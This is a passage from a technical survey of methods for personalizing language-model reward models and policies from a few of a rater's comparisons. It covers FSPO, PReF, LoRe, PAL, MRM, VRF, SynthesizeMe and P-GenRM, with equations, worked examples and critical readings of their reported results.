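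Training has two stages. The policy first learns to imitate preferred answers, which gives a reference model π_ref. It then trains on pairs with the loss

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log[π(y1)/π_ref(y1)] − log[π(y2)/π_ref(y2)].

Here y1 is the answer the rater prefers, β is a constant, and all the probabilities depend on the question and the comparisons in the prompt. h measures how much more the probability of y1 has risen during training than that of y2. The loss has a finite target for h, so it does not favor widening the gap beyond that target. The log ratio for an answer also works as a reward, so the policy contains a personalized reward model.

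Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on synthetic raters. For their broadest task, Roleplay, they wrote 1,500 personas based on age, location and gender, and generated answers that reflected different points of view. Many personas were too vague to determine which answer the rater would prefer, so they had GPT-4o pick an answer at random and add a detail to the persona that would justify it. This reduced the average entropy of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is like going from a 66/34 split on repeated labeling to 97/3. They also labeled every pair of answers in both orders and discarded those where the preferred answer changed.

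The table gives win rates against the original Llama model for synthetic raters and questions that were not used in training. GPT-4o was the judge, with the persona in its prompt.

| Policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model with comparisons in its prompt | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Pooled preference training, no comparisons in the prompt | 72.4% |
| FSPO, 1 comparison | 65.7% |
| FSPO, 2 comparisons | 69.3% |
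| FSPO, 4 comparisons | 72.1% |
| FSPO, 8 comparisons | 82.6% |
| FSPO, 8 comparisons, writing a description of the rater first | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true persona in its prompt | 90.9% |

The pooled policy is the fairer baseline for measuring personalization because it was also trained on this kind of data. FSPO needs eight comparisons to beat it, and its advantage is then about 10 points, much smaller than the 33 points by which its 82.6% win rate exceeds an even split. FSPO also depends heavily on the labels from other raters. With a quarter of the training preferences per rater, its win rate with eight comparisons fell to 69.5%.

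Eight comparisons have at most 2⁸ = 256 possible outcomes, too few to tell 1,500 personas apart. Yet a policy that first writes a description of the rater does almost as well as one given the true persona. The judge's verdicts must therefore have depended on only part of each persona. In one example, the persona was a 53-year-old travel blogger in North America. The policy's description mentioned nature, personal growth and human connection, but not her age, continent or blog.

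### From synthetic raters to real ones

To test whether this training carried over to people, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 participants through Prolific, an online research platform, split evenly across genders and continents. Each participant labeled nine pairs of answers, then saw 11 new questions, each with one answer from FSPO based on those nine choices and one from a baseline. The researchers randomized the order and kept the answers similar in length, formatting and number of viewpoints.

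Participants preferred FSPO in 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and in 72.3% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned to imitate answers from the synthetic dataset. A policy trained only on synthetic raters can therefore write answers that real people prefer, although its win rate against the original model was lower than the 82.6% in simulation.

It is less clear how much the nine labels contributed. The study did not include a policy trained on pooled preferences as a baseline, and in simulation such a policy won 72.4% of comparisons with the original model. Some participants may have liked the FSPO answers because preference training improves answers for most people. A direct test would compare answers based on a participant's own nine choices with answers based on someone else's. The questions were also harmless requests for recommendations on subjects such as travel, so the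 result may not extend to disagreements about politics or values.

### Uninformative comparisons and saturation

All three methods avoid a training run for each new rater, which matters when there are many raters. Zhao and colleagues tested fine-tuning and reward models for individual people on only one of their 15 topics, because training a model for each person was too expensive. But FSPO has to process the comparisons in its prompt, which limits how many it can use.

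Inference still depends on which comparisons the rater has labeled. A pair on which everyone agrees provides no information about how this rater differs from others. Poddar and colleagues avoided much of this problem by removing such pairs. They also used VPL's distribution over z to choose the questions expected to reduce uncertainty the most. In simulated control tasks, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions. A developer who learns from ordinary conversations has less control over what the rater compares.

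More comparisons help less once the model has identified the few traits that matter. In another of Singh and colleagues' tasks, synthetic raters wanted reviews that were positive or negative, and short or long. For raters with new combinations of these traits, going from four to eight comparisons raised FSPO's win rate only from 71.3% to 73.6%. The original model's win rate, with the comparisons placed in its prompt, fell from 61.9% to 59.1%. On Roleplay, where raters differ in many more ways, FSPO's win rate was still rising at eight comparisons, so the data don't show where it would level off.

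## Models that mix shared reward functions in rater-specific proportions

An encoder has to learn from other people's data how to turn a set of comparisons into a useful description of a rater. This is much simpler if all raters judge responses by the same few qualities and differ only in how much weight they give each one. The model can then learn one scoring function per quality from all raters' data and fit only one weight per quality for each new rater.

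Three research groups proposed this design at about the same time. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF (personalization via reward factorization), Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, call theirs low-rank reward modeling.

### A reward as a weighted sum

Rater u's reward for response y to prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y).

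All raters share the K base reward functions φ, and w_u is the list of rater u's weights. Training finds functions that help predict the labels, so nobody has to name the qualities in advance. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the main differences their base functions had captured, its answers included formality and conciseness, two of the traits they had used to build the dataset.

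In a comparison, only the difference between the two responses matters:

P(rater u picks y1) = sigmoid(w_u · Δ), where Δ = φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2).

Once the base functions are fixed, Δ is a list of K known numbers for each comparison and only the K weights are unknown, so estimating them is ordinary logistic regression. PReF has six or eight weights per rater, whereas the ten-vector embedding in P-RLHF has about 41,000 numbers. The loss is convex in the weights, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Barreto and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network that takes the rater's numbers as input, and it did poorly with ten labels from each new rater.

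The weighted sum also simplifies text generation. Bose and colleagues point out that a developer can train one policy for each base function and combine these policies in any proportions, so serving a new rater doesn't require training another one.

### One answer and one gradient step

Suppose the two base functions are brevity and formality, and every new rater starts from the shared weights (0.2, 0.4). Response y1 is longer and more formal than y2, with Δ = (−1, 1). The score gap is −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, so the model predicts the rater will pick y1 with probability 0.55, but the rater picks y2.

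The gradient of the loss is the predicted probability of y1 times Δ, or (−0.55, 0.55). A gradient step of size 1 subtracts this gradient from the weights, which become about (0.75, −0.15). The gap is now −0.90 and the predicted probability of y1 is 0.29, so a single answer has reversed the prediction.

But the answer doesn't show whether the rater preferred y2 because it was shorter, because it was less formal, or both. The gradient changes both weights by the same amount in opposite directions, so their sum stays at 0.6. A pair that differed only in length would help separate these reasons, which is why PReF chooses which pairs to ask about instead of drawing them at random.

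Further steps on the same answer would keep widening the gap, and the weights would grow without limit. PReF prevents this by adding an L2 penalty, (β/2)‖w‖², to the loss. With β = 1, the best fit to this one answer is about (0.34, −0.34), and the predicted probability of y1 is 0.34. The penalty pulls the weights toward zero, so the model predicts no preferences for a rater who has given no answers.

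### How PReF learns the base functions

Learning the base functions is harder than fitting a new rater. The weights and the functions are both unknown and are multiplied together, so the loss is no longer convex. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training from a random start gave unstable results.

They therefore begin with a table that has one row per rater and one column per response pair, with a 1 where the rater picked y1 and a 0 where the rater picked y2. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds a few patterns that reproduce the table as closely as possible. For example, if two raters picked y1 only on pairs 1 and 3, and two others picked it only on pair 2, the patterns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) are enough to reproduce all four rows. SVD gives K numbers for each rater, which become the starting weights, and K numbers for each pair. A neural network then learns to predict the pair's numbers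 from the text, so it can also score responses outside the table.

The SVD start is only approximate, because the table contains choices while the weighted sums should equal log odds. PReF then adjusts the network and the weights together to maximize the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the labels, with an L2 penalty on the weights. The penalty discourages extreme values, which can arise because doubling every weight and halving every base function leaves the predictions unchanged. It doesn't fully determine the scale, since training could still reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights and enlarging the functions. Both the SVD start and the penalty made results more consistent across ten training runs. Without the SVD start, results varied much more, especially for new raters.

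PReF is initialized with SVD, so it needs several raters to judge the same pairs. This is why its PRISM labels are synthetic. Fifty simulated participants labeled each pair, which filled about 3% of the table of raters and pairs.

More base functions can describe finer differences between people, but each adds a weight to estimate for every new rater. With 40 labels per new rater on the synthetic PRISM data, AUC improved little beyond six functions.

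### PReF with simulated raters and volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and with PAL, a method based on prototype raters, on simulated raters from the Attributes dataset. The table shows the results by the number of answers each new rater gave. Shenfeld and colleagues describe these figures as AUC in the paper's text, but as win rates over the original model's responses in their table's caption.

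| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The margins of error are about two points, so PReF and VPL are level after five answers. After 20 answers, PReF is ahead and VPL has stopped improving. These conditions suit PReF well, because the response pairs in Attributes differ on the same traits that define the raters. A reward model trained separately on one rater's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF needed for the same result.

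On the synthetic PRISM data, PReF also did better than instructions participants had written themselves. Responses based on a participant's own system prompt won 61.9% of comparisons with unpersonalized responses, while PReF's responses won 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten. However, language models supplied both the raters' labels and the final verdicts.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in technical fields at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which PReF used to estimate their weights, and then 15 more between a GPT-4o answer and a personalized version of it. The base functions came from the simulated raters in Attributes. Volunteers preferred the personalized answer in 67% of the later comparisons (95% confidence interval, 57.4% to 76.6%).

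That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent comparisons would give, which suggests that the benefit varied from person to person. A breakdown for 25 participants supports this. Some chose the personalized answer nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base functions may not have covered what the indifferent participants cared about.

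As in the FSPO study, the win rate may not be due to personalization alone. GPT-4o produced each personalized answer by revising the original to show two traits, and the revision may have improved the answer for volunteers in general. The study did not compare these revisions with ones chosen for the average volunteer.

### LoRe and the sign of the weights

LoRe trains on embeddings from an existing reward model. In its simplest version, the embeddings stay frozen and a single linear layer turns them into the base reward functions. The training loss averages over each rater's comparisons before averaging over raters, so raters with many comparisons don't dominate. For a new rater, LoRe keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the rater's weights on them, as PReF does.

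The main difference is that LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A rater's score gap is then a weighted average of the gaps from the base functions. If every base function favors y1, the model predicts that every rater will prefer y1. LoRe can't use the example's weights of (0.75, −0.15), so it would need another base function that rewards informality to represent a rater who dislikes formal answers.

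Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured the effect of restricting the weights on 60 simulated raters, many of whom had opposite preferences. With one base function, LoRe's accuracy was 50.9%, about the same as guessing, while a version with unrestricted weights reached 89.0%. With two base functions, LoRe reached 88.8%, because one could score responses in the opposite direction to the other. LoRe can therefore represent opposite tastes despite the restriction, but it needs extra base functions to do so.

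### Reward features learned from many raters

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues has the same form as PReF, with weights of either sign, but it isn't initialized with SVD and doesn't need raters to judge the same pairs. They replaced the final layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, with one that has up to 128 outputs, and trained the model on labels with rater IDs. The analysis behind the method supports collecting labels from many raters rather than many labels from each.

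One experiment controlled how much raters differed by simulating them with 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated rater either liked or disliked each property, which makes 8,192 possible raters. The model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features from the raters' choices. With ten labels from each of 500 new raters, it predicted about 70% of their choices correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same number of labeled examples in their prompts.

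They also fitted new raters' weights to features from a pooled reward model, but this was no more accurate than the pooled model itself. Features that predict average preferences can leave out the properties people disagree about, and reweighting can't recover them. Rater IDs therefore matter during the shared training, before weights are fitted for new raters.

In another test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the raters and held out one at a time. With 50 labels from the held-out model, reward features matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. The researchers had kept only pairs on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the advantage applies to pairs on which raters are divided.

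*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) offers further evidence that the choice of shared functions matters. It tests mixtures of experts, models that combine several scoring networks, on five simulated PersonalLLM raters with 50 labels each. A sparse mixture improved after adaptation, but two other mixtures became less accurate. There was little room for improvement because the comparisons used each rater's highest- and lowest-ranked responses, and a single reward model already averaged 92.4%.

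### PAL's prototype raters

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each rater as a weighted average of K prototypes. As in LoRe, the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. PAL's two versions differ in what a prototype is.

In PAL-A, each prototype is an ideal point in the space of response embeddings. A rater's ideal point is a blend of these prototypes, and responses closer to that point score higher. PAL-A can therefore represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. If a rater's ideal length is 50 words, a 40-word answer beats both a 20-word answer and an 80-word one. A single weight on length could not produce both results, because it would always favor either longer or shorter answers. However, PAL-A passes the ideal point through a neural network before measuring distances, so fitting a new rater is no longer a simple logistic regression.

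In PAL-B, each prototype is a function that turns the prompt into a direction in embedding space. The score measures how well the response matches a blend of these directions, mixed in the rater's proportions. Bose and colleagues show that this is a special case of the weighted sum, with each prototype acting as one base reward function.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL-B on the version of Reddit TL;DR in which each simulated rater always prefers either longer or shorter summaries. PAL-B was 92.8% accurate on seen raters and 91.6% on unseen raters who had each supplied ten labels. The paper compares the latter figure with 55.3% for P-RLHF, but P-RLHF had no labels from the unseen raters, so the gap is due more to those ten labels than to a better method.

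The task was also very simple. With two prototypes whose weights add up to 1, a single number represents each rater, and in this dataset that number only has to indicate whether the rater likes long summaries. PAL's low scores on Attributes, which has 84 kinds of rater, suggest that ten labels may not be enough when preferences are more varied. Differences in tuning may also have contributed to the low scores.

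### Learning where the weights should start

The one-step example assumed starting weights of (0.2, 0.4). Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), by Cai and colleagues, instead learns the starting weights w₀ so that one gradient step produces weights that predict well for as many raters as possible. It uses model-agnostic meta-learning, a general technique for training models that adapt quickly.

For each rater in training, MRM uses 10% of their labels to take one step from w₀:

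w_u = w₀ − α × (gradient of the loss on those labels).

It then measures the loss of w_u on the other 90%. An outer training loop changes w₀ and the base functions to reduce this second loss. Because this loss is measured after adaptation, starting weights that are slightly worse for the average rater can be better if they are easier to adjust. A new rater's weights start from w₀ and need only one or a few steps.

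Changing the base functions also affects how much one answer counts. If the outputs in the earlier example were twice as large, Δ would be (−2, 2) and the same step would reduce the predicted probability of y1 from 0.60 to 0.01, which is too large a change to base on one choice. The outer loop tests each step on the rater's other labels, so it penalizes base functions that make the predictions change too much or too little.

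Cai and colleagues also give more influence to raters whose choices the model predicts poorly. They multiply each rater's loss L by sigmoid((L − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold and γ controls how gradually the multiplier changes. With τ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, a rater with a loss of 1.2 has a multiplier of 0.73, and one with a loss of 0.2 has a multiplier of 0.27. This protects raters with unusual tastes, but a rater who chooses inconsistently can also have a high loss. The multiplier depends only on the loss, so training may give extra weight to noise.

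Tests on PRISM suggest that the meta-learned starting point contributes most to accuracy. The full method was 64.9% accurate on unseen raters. Accuracy fell to 63.1% without meta-learning and to 63.8% when a single network replaced the combined base functions. It was 64.5% without the extra weight on hard-to-fit raters, but the difference from the full method was no larger than the variation between random splits of the data.

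The individual step's contribution to this accuracy is less certain. Cai and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 on PRISM with Adam, an optimizer whose first step changes each weight by roughly the step size. In the example, that would move the weights only to (0.201, 0.399) and leave the probability at 0.55. A step this small can change predictions noticeably only if the base functions have much larger outputs than in the example. Accuracy rose as unseen raters supplied more labels, which suggests that adaptation has some effect, but none of the three ablations measures that effect by keeping raters at w₀.

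### Adding uncertainty to the weights

PReF, LoRe and MRM each produce one set of weights for a rater, whether the rater has given three labels or three hundred. Variational reward factorization (VRF) represents uncertainty about the rater by combining the weighted sum with an encoder that, like VPL's, describes each rater as a Gaussian distribution (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*).

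The encoder produces a separate Gaussian for each of the rater's comparisons, then combines them, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. If one Gaussian has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0 and variance 0.25, their precisions are 1 and 4, and the combined mean and variance are both 0.2. Every additional comparison reduces the variance, and clear comparisons reduce it more than ambiguous ones.

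Each base reward function also has a learned Gaussian. VRF compares it with the rater's Gaussian using the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which here depends on the differences in their means and standard deviations. Closer base functions receive larger weights, and the weights add up to 1. Handling a new rater therefore takes only one pass through the encoder. Excluding the time the language model takes to process the comparisons, computing the weights took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for PAL, LoRe and PReF.

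VRF also makes predictions less confident when the base functions disagree. Suppose a rater has equal weights on two functions whose score gaps for a pair are 2 and −1. The average gap is 0.5, which would give a probability of 0.62 without this adjustment. VRF divides the average gap by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the gaps' weighted variance, here 2.25. The probability falls to 0.59. If all the weight were on one function, v would be zero and the prediction would not change.

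This adjustment depends on the weights and doesn't directly measure the model's uncertainty about the rater. A rater with few labels doesn't automatically receive more even weights. If all the base functions' Gaussians have the same spread, the rater's own variance doesn't affect the weights.

The adjustment still seems to help. When Lee and colleagues trained VRF with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss instead, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.6% on PersonalLLM and from 61.8% to 58.2% on PRISM. They also measured calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and how often the predictions were right. On PRISM, the error was 0.027 for VRF and 0.084 for a pooled model. On Reddit TL;DR with 150 training comparisons per rater, VRF's error was slightly higher than the pooled model's, 0.122 against 0.116.

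The same experiments show that a point estimate fitted to a few labels can predict a rater's preferences less accurately than a model that ignores who the rater is. On the most diverse PersonalLLM raters, PReF, which uses such an estimate, was 94.4% accurate for seen raters but 81.1% for unseen ones. A pooled model was 90.5% accurate on the unseen raters, and VRF reached 95.1%. Each of these simulated raters closely resembles one of ten reward models, which should make it easier to match them to a small set of shared types.

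The methods differ mainly in which weights they allow and how they fit them.

| Method | Rater weights | Fitting a new rater |
|---|---|---|
| PReF | Positive or negative | Logistic regression with an L2 penalty |
| LoRe | Not negative, add up to 1 | Logistic regression within those limits |
| Reward features | Positive or negative | Logistic regression |
| PAL | Not negative, add up to 1 | Gradient descent on the prototype weights |
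| MRM | Positive or negative | One or a few gradient steps from learned starting weights |
| VRF | Not negative, add up to 1 | One pass through an encoder |

### Separating shared and individual preferences

A model with rater weights can beat an existing reward model without learning anything about individuals, because its base functions may simply predict the average rater better. Eldagla and colleagues separate the two effects by writing each rater's weights as

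w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u is the rater's own deviation. After training, they set every δ_u to zero and measure how much accuracy falls.

Removing the individual deviations hardly changed the model's accuracy on real people's choices. The test used 200 raters from Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model was about three points more accurate than the existing reward model it was built on, but removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The deviations didn't improve accuracy even for raters with at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a rater's own weights predicted their choices no better than another rater's weights did.

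Few-shot adaptation did not help either. For 60 unseen raters, fitting δ_u to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than using w̄ alone. Using up to 50 comparisons eliminated this loss but did not improve accuracy over w̄ alone.

LoRe did worse on the same Community Alignment data. It fitted 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only about 61% of the test choices, three points below the original reward model. Bose and colleagues reported higher accuracies for LoRe, but Eldagla and colleagues say that Bose's group has since indicated in private correspondence that a bug in the released data preparation affected those figures.

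The lack of a gain could mean that the method cannot detect individual preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM embeddings, and accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 54% to 83%. Each rater had therefore provided enough data for the method to find a strong preference that the embeddings represent clearly. The method could still miss weaker preferences, or ones that change with the subject. The embeddings were also frozen and came from a pooled reward model, which may have discarded some of what people disagree about, as in the experiment by Barreto and colleagues.

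How the response pairs were made may also matter. PReF's volunteers chose between an answer and a version rewritten to show particular traits, while PRISM participants compared unmodified responses from several language models.

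## Models that describe a rater's criteria in words

Rater weights can only change how much each base reward function counts, so the reward model can't account for any quality that none of the functions measures. A language model can instead read a rater's comparisons, describe what the rater seems to value, and judge new responses by that description. It can draw on a good deal of information from pretraining about what people want from an answer and why, which a new set of weights lacks. FSPO also performed better when it wrote a description of the rater before answering.

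A few comparisons usually fit more than one description of a rater's criteria. Suppose a rater asks whether coffee raises blood pressure and prefers an answer that cites a study and says the evidence is mixed over one that does neither, then makes the same kind of choice on a question about vitamin D. "Wants sources" and "wants uncertainty acknowledged" explain both choices equally well. But they predict opposite choices if one new answer cites three studies for a firm conclusion and the other cites none but states what is unknown. A language model that writes down only the first criterion is guessing, even if it words the criterion confidently.

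### SynthesizeMe

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, deal with this ambiguity by checking explanations against the rater's other choices. Their method is designed for raters with about 5 to 15 comparisons and holds some of them back for the check. It has three steps:

1. **Propose and check explanations.** A language model that knows nothing about the rater reads a prompt and two responses, reasons about which one the rater might prefer, and makes a prediction. SynthesizeMe discards the reasoning if the prediction is wrong. It does this for ten random subsets of the comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the held-back choices.
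2. **Write a persona.** The language model turns the surviving explanations into a short portrait of the rater. An automatic prompt optimizer wrote the instructions for this step using PRISM raters, and the same instructions also worked on other data.
3. **Choose examples.** With the persona in the prompt, SynthesizeMe runs another ten trials to find which of the rater's past comparisons help most. The final prompt contains the persona and these examples.

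The check in the first step is weak with so few comparisons. If it uses three, a set of explanations with no predictive value has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. At least one of ten such independent sets would do so about 74% of the time.

Ryan and colleagues tested each part of the prompt on real people's choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. The table shows pairwise accuracy for two sizes of Llama. The 95% margins of error are about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.2 points on PRISM.

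| Judge's prompt | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the rater | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

With the larger model, the persona alone was no better than no information, and adding it to the examples didn't help. The 8B model did better, at 61.6% and 55.2%, using persona-writing instructions that Ryan and colleagues had optimized with the 70B model. The best result on Chatbot Arena was 4.4 points higher than that of a judge with a running list of facts about the rater, similar to ChatGPT's memory. Pooled reward models fine-tuned on the same kind of data were more accurate than any of these prompts.

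A persona can fit a rater without being specific to them. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, so Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched its participant's statement. With the 70B model, 56% of personas did, but 46% to 47% matched the statement of a randomly chosen participant. Many of the personas on Chatbot Arena described people who like analytical depth or structured information, which is true of many people.

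### Training a model to write useful criteria

SynthesizeMe searches for a good prompt and leaves the language model unchanged. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to write criteria that predict a rater's choices. It is a generative reward model, meaning it writes an assessment before giving a score. It reads three of the rater's past comparisons, infers a persona, lists weighted criteria and scores the new responses against them.

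It rewrites the criteria for every prompt, because the same person may want different things in different situations. For one rater's request for music recommendations, helpfulness received 30 points out of 100 and creativity 10. For the same rater's question about moral responsibility, creativity was no longer a criterion and philosophical engagement received 15.

Training begins with assessments written by OpenAI's o3, which sees the rater's past choices and any preferences the rater has stated. Zhang and colleagues filter these assessments and train a Llama model to imitate the rest. The next stage uses reinforcement learning. The model now has to infer the rater's criteria from a few past comparisons, and its reward is

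0.5 × coverage + 1 × correct.

Coverage is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assessment reflects the rater's stated preferences. If the rater stated none, a language model infers some from the rater's past choices. "Correct" is 1 if the response the rater chose gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. An assessment that covers half the preferences and is correct earns 1.25, while one that covers them all and is wrong earns 0.5. The last stage gradually adds harder comparisons and rewards only correct verdicts.

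The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B as Zhang and colleagues add each part.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Prompted to write a persona and criteria | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| After imitation training | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| After training on harder comparisons | 72.7% | 65.3% |
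| With repeated scoring and similar raters | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Writing out a persona and criteria raises scores even without training, by about four points on Chatbot Arena and two on PRISM. On PRISM, most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning. In that stage, removing the reward for correct verdicts lowers scores by two to three points, while removing the reward for coverage lowers them by about one.

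### Pooling with similar raters

In the last row of the table, P-GenRM uses more computation for each judgment. It writes 16 assessments for the rater and averages their scores to reduce the effect of one bad guess about the rater's criteria. To draw on similar raters as well, Zhang and colleagues group the written descriptions of all raters into 50 clusters and adjust each cluster's center to help predict its members' choices. P-GenRM finds the center nearest to the current rater, selects the eight most similar raters, and scores the responses by their criteria too. The final score is the sum of the average over the 16 assessments and the average over the eight similar raters, so each similar rater counts twice as much as each of the 16 assessments.

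This raised accuracy by about 3 points on average. Most of the gain did not require similar raters, since 32 assessments for the rater alone reached 75.6% and 67.7%. Using 16 similar raters instead of eight reduced accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%, slightly below P-GenRM with no extra scoring. When P-GenRM relied on eight similar raters alone, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%, which suggests that the rater's own comparisons contribute.

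### What the reported gain compares

Zhang and colleagues also report that, without this extra scoring, P-GenRM beats a reward model fine-tuned with SynthesizeMe's prompts by an average of about 2.3 points across both datasets and two sizes of Llama. The leads on PRISM, about 2.5 points at each size, are fairly clear, but those on Chatbot Arena, 2.9 and 1.4 points, are close to the standard errors of about 2 points. The 8B version of P-GenRM beats a pooled reward model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. Some of that lead may come from better general judgment, because the pooled model neither wrote assessments nor was trained with reinforcement learning.

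On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM needed three comparisons from a rater to beat a pooled model, which used none and reached 67.2% accuracy. P-GenRM's accuracy was 59.8% with one comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. It may have overgeneralized from one or two comparisons, or the training settings may have suited three. The levelling off after three comes from a single dataset of 131 raters, so it may not hold elsewhere.

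The evidence from data outside the training set is weaker. Zhang and colleagues gave P-GenRM three past interactions from each person in LaMP-QA, a question-answering dataset, and had it rank six language models by how well they answered. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with those of three language model judges, compared with 0.619 for a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Each average covers three subject areas, and swapping two adjacent models in one area's ranking can change the average by 0.019, the same amount as P-GenRM's lead.

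P-GenRM was also used as the reward for training a Llama 3.1 8B policy that had the rater's past comparisons in its prompt. Three language model judges rated how well the policy's responses suited the rater, and their average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. As in FSPO's test with real people, the comparison did not include a policy trained on pooled preferences.

### Testing a criterion before keeping it

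A criterion can fit everything a person has done and still be useless because it fits most other people too. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with texts people wrote themselves, such as Amazon reviews, instead of comparisons. Its method, PARL, reads some of a person's texts, proposes yes-or-no criteria, and keeps those that the same texts consistently satisfy. The criterion "uses complete sentences" would pass this check for most people.

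PARL therefore also trains the model that proposes the criteria. The training reward is higher if an unseen text by the same person scores above language models' imitations. Without this contrast, every genuine Amazon review met all of its author's criteria, but so did practically every imitation. With it, 93.1% of genuine reviews passed, compared with 27.2% of reviews from a model that made no attempt to personalize. But 90.5% of the strongest imitator's reviews also passed, so the criteria barely separate a person's writing from a good imitation. They also describe how a person writes, which may differ from what that person likes to read.

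*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests written rules against a person's comparisons. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices between research proposals, plus 10 more for the final test. A language model scored every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty and depth. The method predicts choices from a weighted sum of these scores. It starts with weights and rules learned from the verdicts of a panel of language models, then adjusts the weights to the individual researcher.

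If the adjusted weights keep making the same kind of mistake, the method proposes a rule for that researcher. A rule might, for example, add to the score of any proposal that gives explicit resource estimates. To test it, the method leaves out one of the 15 comparisons, refits the weights and the rule's strength to the other 14, and predicts the missing choice. It repeats this for all 15. The rule stays only if it

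- applies to at least five comparisons;
- corrects at least one wrong prediction and spoils no correct ones;
- makes the predicted probabilities fit the choices better.

This test is stricter than SynthesizeMe's, but the left-out comparisons are not entirely independent of the rule, which was a response to mistakes on the same 15 choices.

Fan and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if it is right in both presentation orders, and they give more weight to choices the researcher was sure of. On this measure, the full method scored 0.693 and SynthesizeMe scored 0.477. The shared starting point, which contained no information about the individual, scored 0.680, so the lead over SynthesizeMe is mostly due to better general judgment of proposals. Adjusting the weights gave 0.679, so the personal rules account for the full method's small improvement over the starting point, about one of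 the 70 test comparisons.

The average may hide larger effects on individuals. Fan and colleagues give the example of two researchers who judged the same ten pairs and disagreed on five. The shared model made identical predictions for both, so it could not be right about both on any of those five. The full method was right about both on three. Over all ten pairs, the full method made eight correct predictions for one researcher, up from four with the shared model, and six for the other, down from seven.

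### Reading the description and paying for it

A rater can read a written description and object to it, unlike a latent vector. In P-GenRM's description for the question about moral responsibility, values were worth only 5 points out of 100 in the criteria, even though the analysis described this rater as caring more about values on ethical topics. A reader can spot that mismatch without testing the model, but can't confirm by reading that the criteria are right or that they determined the score. Developers can also use a description written by one language model with another. Ryan and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could use prompts produced by the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

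A language model uses general knowledge to fill in gaps about a rater, which can lead it to stereotype. From two questions about retirement savings, it might infer an older, cautious rater who wants formal answers. None of these studies measured how often this happens. Even accurate demographic details were of limited use on PRISM, where the 70B judge reached 53.9% accuracy when given a participant's real demographics, compared with 54.4% when given no information and 57.8% when given examples of past choices.

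Written judgments are also slow. With the extra scoring, P-GenRM writes 24 assessments each time it judges a prompt's responses. On eight A100 GPUs, the Chatbot Arena test took 23 minutes with this scoring and 14 without it. An 8B reward model with SynthesizeMe's prompts took 24 minutes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model that outputs only a number can be faster, which matters in reinforcement learning because training requires a score for every response the policy generates.

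## What sets the number of comparisons needed

P-GenRM needed three comparisons from a Chatbot Arena rater to beat a pooled model, while Eldagla and colleagues saw no gain on Community Alignment from as many as 50. Four factors explain much of this gap: how many ways raters differ, how noisy their answers are, how well each question separates different kinds of raters, and how much the model has already learned from other raters.

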